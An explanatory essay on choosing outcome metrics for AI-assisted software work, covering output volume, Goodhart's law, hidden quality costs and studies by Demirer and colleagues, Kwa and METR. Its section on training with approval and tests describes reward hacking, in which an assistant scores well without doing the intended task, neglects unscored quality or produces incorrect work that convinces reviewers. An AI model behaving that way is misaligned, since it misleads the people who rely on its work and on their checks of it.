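# Choosing outcome metrics for AI-assisted work when output volume misleads

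## What is being measured, and why can output volume mislead?

AI assistants are programs, built on large language models, that write code, draft documents and help with research. Some complete a line of code as a programmer types. Others, known as agents, take on a whole task, running commands and reading the output until they have a result to deliver. Organisations that pay for these tools want to know whether work has improved. The easiest figure to get is output volume, which is the amount produced, such as lines of code, pages or papers, regardless of its value. An outcome metric measures what the work achieved for the people who use it or build on it.

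Output volume can rise without a matching improvement in outcomes because an AI assistant reduces the effort of writing code more than the effort of checking it. *AI-Era Software Developer Productivity and Performance Metrics* (Luo and Guo, 2026) points out that counts of lines and commits can keep rising while a shortage of reviewers limits how much an organisation delivers. The result is often a quality problem that is not visible at delivery and that someone has to deal with later or elsewhere. Software work has the fullest record of such problems because its tools log every change with a date and an author.

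### One change, from request to use

For example, an online shop's customers might ask to pay with gift cards. The change to allow this passes through eight stages, and the shop can count or time something at each one.

| Stage | What happens | What one can read off |
|---|---|---|
| Request | Support staff file a ticket asking for gift cards | Start of the clock from idea to customer |
| Code | A developer, an assistant or both write the program text | Lines of code, acceptance rate of AI suggestions, hours spent |
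| Commit | The developer saves a snapshot to the project's recorded history | Number of commits |
| Pull request | The developer proposes the change to the shared code | Number and size of pull requests |
| Review | Colleagues read it, comment and ask for corrections | Waiting time, comments, requested changes |
| Merge | The approved change joins the shared code | Merged pull requests, time from opening to merge |
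| Release | The team packages a version and deploys it, that is, puts it into live service | Deployment frequency, time from commit to deployment |
| Use | Customers pay with gift cards, or fail to | Failures, bug reports, repairs, how many people use the feature |

Several of these time metrics look alike but cover different stages of the work. *EngThrive* (Houck, Bozarth and colleagues, 2026) describes the measurement system that Microsoft runs across tens of thousands of its developers. Its main speed metric runs from the first planning to when customers have the work, and the time from opening a pull request to merging it is only one component. A team can merge quickly and still deliver slowly if vague requirements delay the work before the first commit or manual approvals delay it after the merge. Change lead time, as defined in *DORA's software delivery performance metrics* (Harvey),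 runs from commit to deployment, so it excludes planning.

Counts at the coding stage cover only a small part of a developer's work. Houck and colleagues report that writing new code takes up about 15% of an average developer's day, or 25 to 30% including testing and debugging.

### The metric families

Volume metrics count output, such as lines of code, commits and pull requests. Time metrics record how long a task or stage takes, based on a stopwatch, system logs or the worker's own estimate. Churn is the share of new code that developers rewrite or delete within a set period, often two weeks. Review effort is the time others spend reviewing a piece of work, the comments they make and the changes they request before they accept it.

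Defect metrics count faults that appear as failing tests, bug reports or incidents in live service. One widely used metric is the change fail rate, the share of deployments that need immediate intervention, such as rolling back to the previous version. Defect counts include only the faults somebody found, so they miss escaped defects, which pass review and testing, until someone discovers them in use, if at all.

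Downstream rework is the effort people spend correcting or redoing work that was handed over as done. Researchers at DORA, a long-running research programme on software delivery, came to think that their change fail rate had for years been an indirect measure of rework. To test this, in 2024 they introduced a separate deployment rework rate, which is the share of deployments that are unplanned and result from an incident in live service.

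Researchers have not agreed on which of these to use, so two studies that both report a gain in "productivity" may have measured different things. In *Fragmented Markers, Mixed Results*, Wittig, Mailach and Siegmund (2026) reviewed 45 studies of coding assistants and found 187 different measures of productivity or something close to it. A typical study used about five. Time was the most common category. Studies that set out to measure productivity relied mainly on time, output and properties of the code, and seldom measured developers' well-being. Even "task completion time" was measured in seconds in one study and as a rating on an agreement scale in another, so often only the direction of results could be compared, not their size.

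### Proxies and Goodhart's law

Nearly all of these metrics are proxies, which people measure in place of the thing they care about. A proxy's construct validity is how well it captures that thing. Third Bit's *Defining Productivity* illustrates the term with lines of code per day, which has low construct validity because a programmer can write more lines by making the code worse.

In the early 1980s Apple measured its programmers by lines of code. Bill Atkinson, who wrote the company's QuickDraw graphics library, once replaced existing code with a shorter, faster algorithm and reported −2,000 lines on his timesheet, so the improvement counted as a loss. A measure also stops being a good measure when it becomes a target, which is known as Goodhart's law. Atkinson ignored the target, but a colleague worried about the count would have kept the slower code, and the figures would have looked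 good.

A proxy can also mislead when nobody is trying to influence it. In the first two months of compulsory remote work in 2020, pull requests per developer at Microsoft rose by more than 20%, while 78% of developers reported feeling burned out, according to Houck and colleagues. Someone who saw only the pull request figure might have concluded that developers were doing well.

Many organisations already distrust their numbers. LeadDev's *The struggle to prove AI productivity gains* (2026) reports a survey of more than 700 engineering professionals in which 75% struggled to measure AI's impact. Multitudes, the company behind the survey, sells software for measuring engineering teams, so it has a commercial interest in that result. But LeadDev's own 2025 survey had a similar result, with 60% of respondents naming a lack of clear metrics as a challenge, more than named any other. In a February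 2026 survey by Luo and Guo, practitioners had only moderate confidence in their current metrics. They reported relying widely on volume measures because those are easy to collect, but mostly wanted a portfolio of metrics instead.

Asking developers for their opinions instead of counting output does not solve the measurement problem. Chen, He and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Commit*, surveyed 2,989 developers at the bank BNY Mellon about their satisfaction with an AI assistant and the time they thought it saved them. The two answers correlated only weakly (r = 0.34), and over a hundred developers who reported the largest savings were neutral or dissatisfied. In interviews, developers and managers also mentioned the burden on reviewers and the loss of expertise among junior staff, which neither survey question covers.

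Some people who build coding agents distrust code volume as a measure. *How Do Practitioners Build SE Agents?* (Lyu, Williams and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with 20 of these builders and a survey of 80 more. At one interviewee's organisation, AI-generated code had grown from about four million lines a year to a projected fifteen million a month, and the interviewee had no way to put a value on any of it. This person compared code volume to a canary in a coal mine and said that a rise deserves attention, but managers should not judge anyone's performance by it.

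### Training on approval and on tests

Developers build an AI assistant by adjusting a language model until its work scores well, so what the score measures shapes the assistant. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes one method. Developers first train a model to follow instructions. They then collect people's choices between alternative replies and fit a second model, the reward model, to those choices. Finally, they adjust the assistant so that its replies earn high scores from the reward model. The fit usually assumes that people prefer reply A to reply B with probability σ(r_A − r_B), where r is a reply's score and σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)) (*Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, 2026). The scores therefore reflect what raters liked at the time, including anything that misled them. For code, automatic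 tests can do the scoring. *Exploring Pass-Rate Reward in Reinforcement Learning for Code Generation* (2026) compares two such rewards, one that is 1 if the code passes every test and 0 otherwise, and one equal to the share of tests passed. Developers also combine these methods. The *Qwen3-Coder-Next Technical Report* (2026), on a coding model from Alibaba's Qwen team, describes an AI judge that ranks replies on accuracy, usefulness and style, as well as rewards from tests that other models wrote.

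A score can cover more than this, and *Reward Engineering for Software Tasks* (2026) lists security and readability among the qualities that rewards can reflect, but every practical score leaves something out. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) analyses an idealised case in which people value several attributes of an outcome, limited resources force trade-offs among them, and the score rises with only some of them. It proves that if optimisation settles at a final state, every omitted attribute is at its minimum there, because otherwise the optimiser could raise the score by giving up a little of an omitted attribute for more of a scored one. Real training stops well short of that limit, and omitted qualities sometimes improve along with scored ones (clear code may be easier to get right), so the theorem does not imply that assistants write the worst code that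 passes. It does mean that the score itself does not protect the omitted qualities. This neglect does not require bad intent. Reward hacking means scoring well on the measure without doing the intended task, and *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) includes under-investment in unmeasured quality among its forms. The economists Holmström and Milgrom showed in 1991 that human agents also shift effort towards measurable tasks, and *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (2026) builds on their result.

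### Five hidden quality costs

Suppose the gift-card change has gone live and the ticket is closed. It may still carry five kinds of cost.

Padding makes output longer without making it do more. One agent builder interviewed by Lyu and colleagues had found the same thousand lines of code in two places, along with a function that nothing called. The old implementation also remained, so anyone reading the code had to understand both versions.

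The change may also contain faults that reviewers miss. For example, the shop might charge a card twice when the connection drops at the wrong moment. Reviewers are more likely to overlook this in a very large change, and the agent builder who found the duplicated lines also described changes of ten or twenty thousand lines that people had given up trying to read. Tests can miss faults too. *CodeMidas* (2026) cites one study in which larger test suites exposed wrong programs that had passed the original suites, and another that documented incorrect repairs passing the tests in SWE-bench, a standard collection of real software problems. An assistant trained on approval may even produce incorrect work that convinces a reviewer.

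New code can also break behaviour that used to work. For example, refunds that worked last month might now fail for any order that a customer paid partly by gift card. Regression tests, which check that old functions still work, catch this if somebody wrote them and runs them. Otherwise, the next developer starts from damaged code. A test of earlier behaviour that already fails at that starting point is called an inherited test failure. *AI-driven Software Development* (2026) recommends tracking the bugs that regression tests find, arguing that lines generated and acceptance rates are weak indicators of quality or stability.

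AI-assisted work can shift effort to other people. A programmer may finish a code change early while a colleague spends the afternoon working out what it does. In *The Fast and Spurious* (2026), frequent users of generative AI reported finishing tasks faster and producing more, but also a heavier code review load and continuing strain from checking the output. These self-reports can't establish how much effort shifts, but measuring only the programmer's speed would miss the shift.

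Last, the work may have little value. The gift-card feature runs perfectly and needs no rework, but almost no customer owns a gift card. As Third Bit observes, a team can do well on every standard delivery metric while building the wrong product.

### Three questions for judging a metric

Does the metric move when a hidden cost rises? How long is the delay? Can the producer improve it without improving the work?

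Lines of code are a poor outcome metric because padding makes code worse but raises the count. An even bigger problem is that the count is easy to game, since anyone can add lines. Its one advantage is that it is available immediately.

The change fail rate is harder to dismiss. It rises if the double charge forces an emergency repair, but it doesn't change with padding or with a small overcharge that no customer notices. A fault can't affect the rate until the code is deployed, and a rare fault may take months to do so, while other developers build on the faulty code. A team can also lower the rate by making many trivial deployments, because the rate is the share of deployments that fail. Pull requests per incident, one of Microsoft's two main quality metrics, has the same weakness, because splitting one change into five pull requests improves the ratio without changing the software.

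The delay matters because a manager who must decide after three months whether to renew an assistant's licence will have plenty of data from the code and merge stages but very little from use. The third question applies to the assistant as well as to the person using it, because a developer who turns a metric into a training reward makes it a literal target for the assistant.

Some metrics vary with how people respond to extra work. Review effort, for example, rises when colleagues struggle through a padded change but falls when they give up reading and approve it. Low review effort may therefore mean either that the work was clean or that nobody checked it.

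## How much of the extra output becomes finished, useful work?

In September 2026, AI agents opened about 110 million pull requests on GitHub, the largest site for hosting code. That was over 40% of the site's pull requests, up from 17% in March (Rojas, 2026, *GitHub's own data shows coding agents opened 110 million pull requests*). But a pull request is only a proposed change, which must still be reviewed, merged and released before it reaches users.

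*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) tracks the extra work through most of these stages. It combines public GitHub data with Microsoft's internal records to study more than 100,000 developers, measuring output from lines of code to releases. It also looks at app stores to see whether people used more software as a result. In the version of 27 May 2026, AI tools raised commits to 2.8 times their earlier level but releases to only 1.3 times. MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* gave the same results in September.

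### Comparing adopters with similar developers

The study covers three generations of tools. Autocomplete, which was all GitHub Copilot did in 2022, suggests code as a developer types. Interactive agents, such as Claude Code, edit files and run programs while the developer watches. Autonomous agents, such as OpenAI's Codex when it runs remotely, take an assigned task and submit a pull request.

Developers chose these tools for themselves, so Demirer and colleagues first had to work out which tools each developer had adopted and when. For Copilot's autocomplete and interactive agent, they used records from Microsoft, which owns GitHub. Other tools leave traces in public code. Claude Code, for example, reads instructions from a file called CLAUDE.md, so the researchers dated adoption from the first time a developer saved such a file.

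A before-and-after comparison would exaggerate the benefit, because people are more likely to try a new tool during a busy spell. The researchers therefore used a matched event study. They paired each adopter with a developer who had not adopted the tool, had been similarly active over the previous 12 weeks and had opened a pull request on the matching date. The partner's data came from exactly one year earlier because comparing developers within 2025 could bias the result in either direction. Someone who seemed not to use AI that year may have used it privately, which would hide part of the effect. People who avoided it may have been less active in general, which would inflate the estimated effect.

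The researchers divided each developer's weekly output by that developer's average in the 11 weeks before adoption, subtracted the partner's figure and averaged the differences. Their preferred estimates cover weeks 21 to 30 after adoption, because the first weeks include a burst of experimenting. In those later weeks, autocomplete raised commits by 36% and interactive agents raised them by 109%. Autonomous agents made additional commits equal to 34% of the developer's earlier output.

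These percentages give every developer equal weight. If one developer goes from 1 commit a week to 2 and another goes from 100 to 110, the average gain is 55%, but their combined output rises by only 11%. The least active quarter of developers gained most. With interactive agents, their commits rose by 217%, compared with 62% for the most active quarter. Total output therefore probably rose by less than the headline figures, which describe the typical adopter's gain.

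To check whether busy spells explained the results, the researchers ran the same analysis on two tools without AI, GitHub Pro (a paid subscription) and Docker (which packages software to run the same way on any machine). Both showed a jump in commits that soon faded. The long-run estimate was 14% for GitHub Pro, which the researchers treat as no effect, and 23% for Docker. Because Docker may really help developers, the researchers regard 23% as an upper limit on the bias. That is far below the 109% estimate for interactive agents but closer to the 36% for autocomplete.

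Other evidence supports the autocomplete figure. Randomised field experiments that Demirer and Musolff helped to run found a gain of about 26% with the same tool. Among developers who adopted Claude Code in its first three weeks, the effect fell and levelled off, then rose sharply when Anthropic released a stronger model, Opus 4.5, in November 2025. A busy period around adoption would not produce a second rise months later.

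Other studies' estimates of the increase in volume vary widely, depending on whose code they count and how they average. Quispe (2026), in *Coding Beyond Your Training*, a preliminary draft, tracked 5,838 developers who adopted Claude Code and estimated about 41 extra commits a month each. *Who is using AI to code?* covers 160,097 developers and puts the rise in code contributions at 3.6%. This lower figure is an average over people who used AI heavily, a little or not at all, mostly before agents were common, so it is compatible with a large effect among adopters. Awan (2026), in *Does Working with AI Agents Change How Developers Code, Test, and Review?*, found that developers' own coding effort stayed stable after they adopted agents, compared with developers in projects without agents.

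### The gain at each stage

Demirer and colleagues' main result is that the gain shrinks on the way from code to release.

| Stage | Autocomplete | Interactive agents | Autonomous agents | All three combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lines of code changed | +228% | +741% | +658% | 17.3 times |
| Files changed | +51% | +187% | +52% | 3.9 times |
| Commits | +36% | +109% | +34% | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests | +11% | +65% | +72% | 2.5 times |
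| Projects worked on | +14% | +26% | +14% | 1.5 times |
| Releases | +10% | +20% | no separate estimate | 1.3 times |

The last column adds up effects that the researchers estimated on different groups of developers, some of whom adopted autocomplete in 2022 and others agents in 2025, so no single group went from one line to seventeen. The separate columns are firmer evidence, and they show the same decline. The main exception is that autonomous agents increase pull requests more than commits, as expected, since these agents open pull requests themselves.

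The steepest drop is the first, between lines and files. Some of it may reflect wordiness rather than lost work, because AI-written code is often wordier than human code. Demirer and colleagues accept that this could inflate line and file counts, but argue that it doesn't affect commits, pull requests or releases. They also checked whether developers were merely splitting their work into smaller commits, and found that lines per commit had not fallen.

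Commits are therefore a safer starting point than line counts, because padding in the line counts can't explain the decline from commits to releases. The combined gain falls from 180% at the commit stage to 30% at release, so about a sixth of it remains. For interactive agents alone, it falls from 109% to 20%.

The release figure leaves out most adopters, because measuring a percentage change requires some releases before adoption and most developers had none in those 11 weeks. Of about 17,300 Claude Code adopters in the commit analysis, only 2,800 remain in the release analysis. The estimate therefore excludes anyone who published a first program with an agent's help. It also varies by tool. Releases rose by 29% among Claude Code adopters, but the estimates for GitHub's interactive agent and Codex were close to zero.

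A release is still a unit of output. If the online shop publishes its gift-card feature on Monday and an emergency repair on Tuesday, that counts as two releases, though a more careful team would have needed only one. The count can also understate progress. A team that publishes a version every month may put twice as many improvements into each one without changing the count. So the 30% rise in releases is a better guide to finished work than the seventeenfold rise in lines, but it does not mean that developers produced 30% more useful software.

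Demirer and colleagues have very limited evidence about quality, only app store ratings and downloads. They have no record of whether the new releases contained more faults or made later changes harder. Their GitHub data also exclude private code, including most software that companies write for their own use. In a check against GitHub's internal data for November 2025, their method found only 24% of the people using autonomous agents, although it captured 73% of those people's agent activity. Companies seem to show a similar pattern. *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026) found that gains in coding did not fully carry through to software output across 718 firms.

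The data are also getting old. The last adopters in Demirer and colleagues' study started in December 2025, and according to GitHub, agents' share of pull requests more than doubled between March and September 2026. Newer agents may help more with the later stages.

### A model of the bottleneck

According to Demirer and colleagues, so much extra code produces so few extra releases because each stage needs both the output of the stage before it and some human effort, and one is a poor substitute for the other. For example, a team with time to review only two changes gains little from having ten finished.

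They express this with a standard economic formula. Let G stand for output after adopting AI divided by output before, so that G = 2 means a doubling. If people put the same effort into each later stage as before, the gain at stage s depends on the gain at the previous stage:

G_s = [θ · G_(s−1)^ρ + (1 − θ)]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ.

Here θ measures how strongly a stage's output responds to a small increase in input from the previous stage. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily extra input from that previous stage can replace human effort. Plenty of code can largely make up for a lack of reviewers when σ is above 1, but not when it is below 1. At zero, whichever of the two is scarcer sets a hard limit on output.

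The researchers chose the values that best fit the autocomplete results, because autocomplete helps only with writing code and any later gain must have come through the earlier stages. The best fit was θ = 0.75 and σ = 0.25, which gives ρ = −3. Autocomplete multiplied lines of code by 3.28. Applying the formula five times gives multipliers of 1.54 for files (measured 1.51), 1.30 for commits (1.36), 1.19 for pull requests (1.11), 1.13 for projects (1.14) and 1.09 for releases (1.10).

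With these values, even unlimited code would raise releases by only about 9.4%, compared with the 9.1% that the formula gives for autocomplete, so a tool that was only better at writing code would add almost nothing. Interactive agents raised releases by 20%, so they must do more than write code, or people must have changed how they spend their time. The number of files changed, an intermediate stage, rose by 187%, whereas the formula predicts a 58% rise if interactive agents only added lines. Demirer and colleagues conclude that agents also help with later stages and that the bottleneck is moving towards release.

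The elasticity of 0.25 is less certain than the measured decline. The researchers fitted two numbers to five results, assumed that every stage behaves alike and held human effort fixed, although they acknowledge that developers would shift their time in practice. They describe the model as highly stylised and its results as suggestive. Wordy code would also produce the pattern expected from a low σ, in which most of the loss occurs at the first step, because it inflates the line counts. The researchers reply that developers accept or reject each autocomplete suggestion themselves, but a developer can easily accept ten lines when three would be enough.

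### More apps but no more use

A release can go unused, so Demirer and colleagues also looked for an effect on users. They gathered monthly data from the Apple App Store, the Google Play Store, the Chrome Web Store (browser extensions), and SourceForge (an older site for desktop software). To measure use of each month's new apps, they counted downloads, or ratings on Apple's store, over the following three months.

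The number of new iPhone and iPad apps rose from between 30,000 and 50,000 a month in 2023 and early 2025 to about 100,000 in April 2026. New Chrome extensions rose from about 5,000 a month in 2023 to 13,000 by mid-2026, though that rise began before agents were available. The number of new Google Play apps stopped a long decline at around 42,000 a month and recovered to about 60,000. SourceForge showed no acceleration.

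Although the number of new apps rose, their total use stayed roughly flat on the Apple and Google stores and fell on Chrome, where it had already been falling. A growing share of new apps had almost no audience. On Apple's store, the share with fewer than 10 ratings after three months rose from about 79% to 86%. The share of Chrome extensions with fewer than 10 downloads rose from 18% to 31%.

This is the closest the study comes to an outcome metric, and it would have revealed the problem with the gift-card feature that works perfectly but almost nobody uses. But it can't show why an app failed. The extra apps may be poor, or they may be as good as earlier ones but compete for the same limited attention. Demirer and colleagues say they cannot tell these explanations apart. They add that three months may be too short, since people take time to discover an app and developers need several rounds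 of feedback to improve it.

They also argue that the new apps did not benefit people by suiting their tastes better either, because then more apps should have reached at least a small audience. But their evidence is about shares, and the number of apps reaching an audience can rise while the share falls. If monthly releases doubled from 50,000 to 100,000 while the share with at least 10 ratings fell from 21% to 14%, the number of such apps would still grow from 10,500 to 14,000. Ratings and downloads are also weak measures of value. An app that eight members of a sports club rely on every week counts as a failure by these measures. The results do rule out a large rise in total early use, which is striking given how many more apps there were.

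### What an eightfold rise in code can show

Most organisations have far less information than this about the later stages. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, reported that in the second quarter of 2026 its contributors merged eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. In July 2026 Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, which evaluates AI systems, tried to work out what one could infer about research output from such a figure. The assumptions and conclusions are Kwa's own, and some colleagues at METR disagree with them.

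Kwa calls the factor by which a researcher's total output rises the uplift, U. It differs from the increase in code, M, because a researcher also reads, plans experiments and talks to colleagues. In the simplest version of Kwa's model, total output is

Y = (code)^β × (other work)^(1 − β),

where β is the share of time that researchers spent coding before they had AI. If AI does nothing for the other work, that part stays constant and U = M^β. Kwa sets β at 0.5, roughly the middle of the answers people gave when asked. Eight times as much code then gives U = 8^0.5 = 2.83.

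The result depends heavily on β. The uplift would be only 1.37 with the 15% that Houck and colleagues reported for writing new code at Microsoft, and 1.87 with 30%, which includes testing and debugging. Researchers at an AI company may well code more than the average Microsoft developer, and Kwa's β refers to the time before AI. Kwa acknowledges substantial uncertainty about β and recommends varying it in a fuller analysis.

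The answer depends surprisingly little on how well code can substitute for other research work. Kwa replaces the simple formula with a more general one that includes an elasticity of substitution σ, as in Demirer and colleagues' model, and assumes that researchers divide their time in the way that produces the most research. Let g be the speed-up per hour of coding. Then

U = [β · g^(σ−1) + (1 − β)]^(1/(σ−1)) and M = g^σ / U^(σ−1).

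Outsiders can't observe g, but they know that M is 8, so they can solve for the rest.

| σ | Speed-up per hour of coding | Share of time now spent coding | Uplift U |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | about 114 times | 3.5% | 2.56 |
| 0.5 | 23.3 times | 17% | 2.75 |
| 1.0 | 8.0 times | 50% | 2.83 |
| 2.0 | 4.8 times | 83% | 2.91 |
| 3.0 | 4.2 times | 95% | 3.07 |

When code is a poor substitute for other work, researchers who can code faster soon have all the code they need and turn to something else. They would produce eight times as much code only if AI had made coding extremely fast, which would also free many hours for other work. When code is a good substitute, they spend nearly all their time on it, so a much smaller speed-up could explain the same eightfold rise. The difference in speed-up nearly offsets the difference in substitutability, so the gain in useful work is similar in both cases.

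The close agreement is partly a coincidence. For σ near 1, the change in the logarithm of U is about β(1 − β)[−ln M + (ln M)²/2](σ − 1). The bracketed term is zero when M is e², or about 7.39, which is close to 8. For a twentyfold rise in code, the estimate would depend much more on σ.

This is why Kwa prefers the amount of code to coding speed as an input for estimating uplift. If a company knew only that each hour of coding had become eight times as productive, the same formula would give an uplift of 2.2 if σ were 0.5 and 4.5 if it were 2. Knowing that total code had risen eightfold would narrow the range to between 2.75 and 2.91. The total is more informative because it also reflects how much time people chose to spend coding, and sensible people would spend less time on it if more code were of little use.

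Kwa's preference is a limited one, since it concerns only which of two early-stage figures to feed into a model.

### Wordy and barely useful code

Kwa's calculation treats a line written in 2026 as equal to a line written before AI. The most obvious reason to doubt this is that code written with AI may be wordier. In an early 2025 experiment, METR randomly assigned which tasks experienced developers could use AI for. Ten developers completed both kinds of task, and they added about 1.83 times as many lines with AI, though the 95% interval is wide, from 1.22 to 2.57.

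If Anthropic's code has become wordier by the same factor, the eightfold rise is equivalent to about 4.4 times as much code written in the old style (8/1.83). The simple formula then gives an uplift of 2.09. Kwa also tried a version in which AI speeds up routine code much more than code where mistakes are costly, and got an uplift between 1.84 and 2.08. With the ends of the experiment's range in place of 1.83, the simple formula gives 1.76 and 2.56. A correction based on ten developers using early-2025 tools isn't enough to establish whether researchers have doubled their output, but it shows how much the estimate depends on padding.

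Kwa doubts that wordiness accounts for more than about half of the eightfold rise. Anthropic's code per person was 2.5 times its earlier level in the last quarter of 2025, 5.8 times in the next quarter and 8 times in the one after. AI already wrote most of the code at the start of that period, and by Kwa's informal account, later models were not much wordier. If so, most of the recent growth has some other cause. But Kwa cautions that once researchers produce code too fast to read it, nobody may notice it getting longer.

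Code can also be concise and correct but of little value. Kwa describes colleagues at METR producing programs they would never have written by hand, including a tool to draw the dependencies between a project's tasks. Someone redid a project's entire statistical method for a single sanity check. These programs were useful, but less so than the code people wrote when each line took effort, and a line count doesn't reflect that difference.

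For example, suppose that out of every eight lines, three are as valuable as the old code and five are worth a tenth as much. The eight lines are then worth 3.5 old lines, and the uplift falls to 1.87. Kwa argues that the value of such code can't be close to zero if people choose their tasks sensibly. Most people at METR get less than a 25-fold speed-up on these extras, so a task worth doing with AI must be worth at least one twenty-fifth as much per hour of hand-coding as their normal work, which is a very low minimum.

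The argument also assumes that people choose sensibly. Kwa concedes that they may write code because working with an agent is fun or convenient, or because company policy encourages it. Goodhart's law also applies. If a company rewards merged code, outsiders can no longer infer from the volume that the code was worth writing.

Kwa estimates an overall uplift of about 2.5 from coding agents alone, and help with other work would add to this. If AI also made the non-coding half of the job 1.3 times as productive, the simple estimate would rise from 2.83 to 3.22. In April 2026, however, Anthropic wrote in its documentation for the model Mythos Preview that AI's contribution was "well short of" doubling the pace of its progress. Kwa points out that the company was probably estimating something else, since AI progress also depends on computing power. Under one formula Kwa cites, an uplift of 2.83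 per researcher would speed up overall progress by a factor of 1.77, and doubling the pace would take an uplift of about 3.5.

### Why the two analyses differ

In Demirer and colleagues' data, developers who adopted interactive agents changed 8.4 times as many lines of code, close to Anthropic's figure, but made only 1.2 times as many releases. Kwa's simple formula would give an uplift of 2.9 for the same increase in code.

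Part of the gap comes from what each study observes. Demirer and colleagues count releases and app use directly. Kwa has no data on completed research at Anthropic and infers its value from the amount of code, assuming people would not have written so much if it weren't worth their time. The groups studied also differ. Many public GitHub developers write code occasionally or as a hobby, and someone who finishes a weekend project faster may take the rest of the weekend off, a benefit that a count of releases misses. Researchers at a company are more likely to put the time they save into more work.

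The models also differ in their assumptions about human effort. Demirer and colleagues hold it fixed at every later stage, while Kwa lets people move their time to wherever it is most useful. For example, suppose code output rises eightfold, code and other work have equal weight, and the elasticity is 0.25, as in Demirer and colleagues' model. If people keep spending the same amount of time on other work, total output rises by a factor of only 1.26. If they reallocate their time optimally, it rises by a factor of about 2.5.

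The higher figure has an implausible implication, though. With such a low elasticity, researchers would produce eight times as much code only if AI had made coding about 270 times faster, and they would now spend 1.5% of their time on it. Kwa rejects elasticities below about 0.5 for this reason. This doesn't refute Demirer and colleagues' estimate, because their σ describes how code combines with human effort at one stage of making software, while Kwa's describes how coding combines with everything else a researcher does.

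Some of this disagreement can be tested. Kwa suggests checking how Anthropic's researchers now divide their time. If coding takes about the same share as before AI, σ is close to 1 and the simple formula is reasonable. If the share has fallen, σ is lower. But time records would not show whether the extra code was any good, and neither study has the data to answer that.

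## Do time to completion and workers' own estimates measure the benefit?

Counts of releases and downloads take months to collect. Time to completion is available as soon as someone finishes a task, and a worker's own estimate of the time saved is even easier to get. *Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents* (2026), a study of a rollout at Microsoft, describes self-reports as the most common evidence on how assistants affect developers' productivity. METR knows of only one study that collected both self-reports and experimental results on the same measure from the same developers, and the two showed effects in opposite directions.

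### METR's 2025 trial

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) describes a randomised trial that METR ran with AI tools from February to June 2025. Sixteen developers completed 246 tasks, averaging two hours each, on mature open-source projects that averaged more than a million lines of code. The developers had worked on these projects for five years on average, and METR paid them $150 an hour.

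Each developer listed real bugs to fix and features to add, then forecast how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip determined whether the developer could use AI for that task. When AI was allowed, developers could use any tool, or none if they thought AI wouldn't help. Most used Cursor Pro, a code editor with a built-in assistant, with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. The developers recorded their screens and reported their hours, including time spent on corrections after a colleague's review.

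The trial measured the percentage change in completion time:

S = (average time with AI allowed ÷ average time without AI) − 1

AI increased completion time by 19%, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39%. A task that took two hours without AI would take about 2 hours 23 minutes with it. The developers had forecast that AI would cut their time by 24%. Afterwards they still believed it had cut their time by 20%, which would have brought the same task down to 1 hour 36 minutes. Outside experts' forecasts were even less accurate, with economists predicting a 39% cut and machine learning specialists 38%.

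Randomising each task stops the choice of when to use AI from distorting the comparison. If developers chose for themselves, they might save AI for tedious jobs or use it only when stuck, and the result would mix the tool's effect with differences between tasks. Most of the developers also worked both with and without AI, so a fast programmer or an awkward project usually affected both averages. Developers described each task before it was randomised, so they couldn't make AI look better by splitting one job into three or writing more lines of code.

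Random assignment can still put more of the hard tasks in one group by chance. This happened slightly in this trial, and the raw average times differed by 34%. The 19% estimate comes from a regression that adjusts for how long the developers had expected each task to take. Even with randomisation, developers know whether they are using AI, so their expectations may have affected how they worked.

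Screen recordings give some idea of where the time went. With AI, developers spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking things up, but they also spent time writing prompts, waiting for output and checking it. They accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions, and most reported making major changes to clean up its code. Becker and colleagues examined 21 possible explanations for the slowdown and found evidence for five, including the size of the projects and how well the developers already knew them. They warned that AI might save a lot of time on small new projects or unfamiliar code.

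The tools in this trial are long out of date, so the 19% slowdown is not a guide to current ones. The developers' misjudgement is more relevant today. They were fairly good at predicting which tasks would take longest, but they thought AI sped them up when it slowed them down, even after many hours of using the tools. The correlation between forecast and actual time was 0.64 with AI and 0.59 without. Some developers found working with AI less effortful, and people may mistake less effort for less time, though Becker and colleagues found no clear evidence that developers were accepting slower work because it was easier.

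### Why the follow-up broke down

METR started a second trial with newer tools in August 2025. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, February 2026) reports the results and explains why the researchers didn't trust them. The trial covered 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. Ten of the developers came from the original study, and the other 47 worked on a wider range of projects, including smaller and newer ones.

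| Trial | Developers | Change in completion time with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2025 | 16 | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Late 2025, returning developers | 10 | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| Late 2025, new developers | 47 | −4% | −15% to +9% |

Both of the later intervals include zero, but posts soon claimed that METR had found an 18% productivity boost. *METR's developer productivity research* (2026) tries to correct this misreading.

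The main problem was that, as agents such as Claude Code spread during 2025, a growing share of developers told METR they would not want to do half their work without AI. The trial therefore missed the people who expected the most from the tools. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably led more people to refuse to take part.

Between 30% and 50% of those who did take part said they had held back some tasks because they did not want to risk having to do them without AI. One developer described avoiding tasks that would take 2 hours with AI and 20 hours by hand. Suppose this developer has one such task and three others that take 2 hours each with or without AI. Together, the four tasks take 26 hours by hand and 8 hours with AI, a saving of 69%. If the developer submits only the other three, the trial will show no saving.

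Some developers were less likely to finish a task when randomly assigned to do it without AI, and one finished none of those tasks. If people abandon the tasks that take longest without AI, the completion times for the rest will make working without AI look faster than it is.

Agents also made time harder to record. A developer might spend 10 minutes instructing an agent, work on something else for 40 minutes while it runs, and then spend 10 minutes checking the result. The task took an hour by the clock but only 20 minutes of the developer's attention. Several developers told METR that this made their time hard to report.

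Others said that agents had led them to favour tasks that AI does well. For some, the quality of their work differed between the two conditions, for example in how much documentation or how many tests they wrote.

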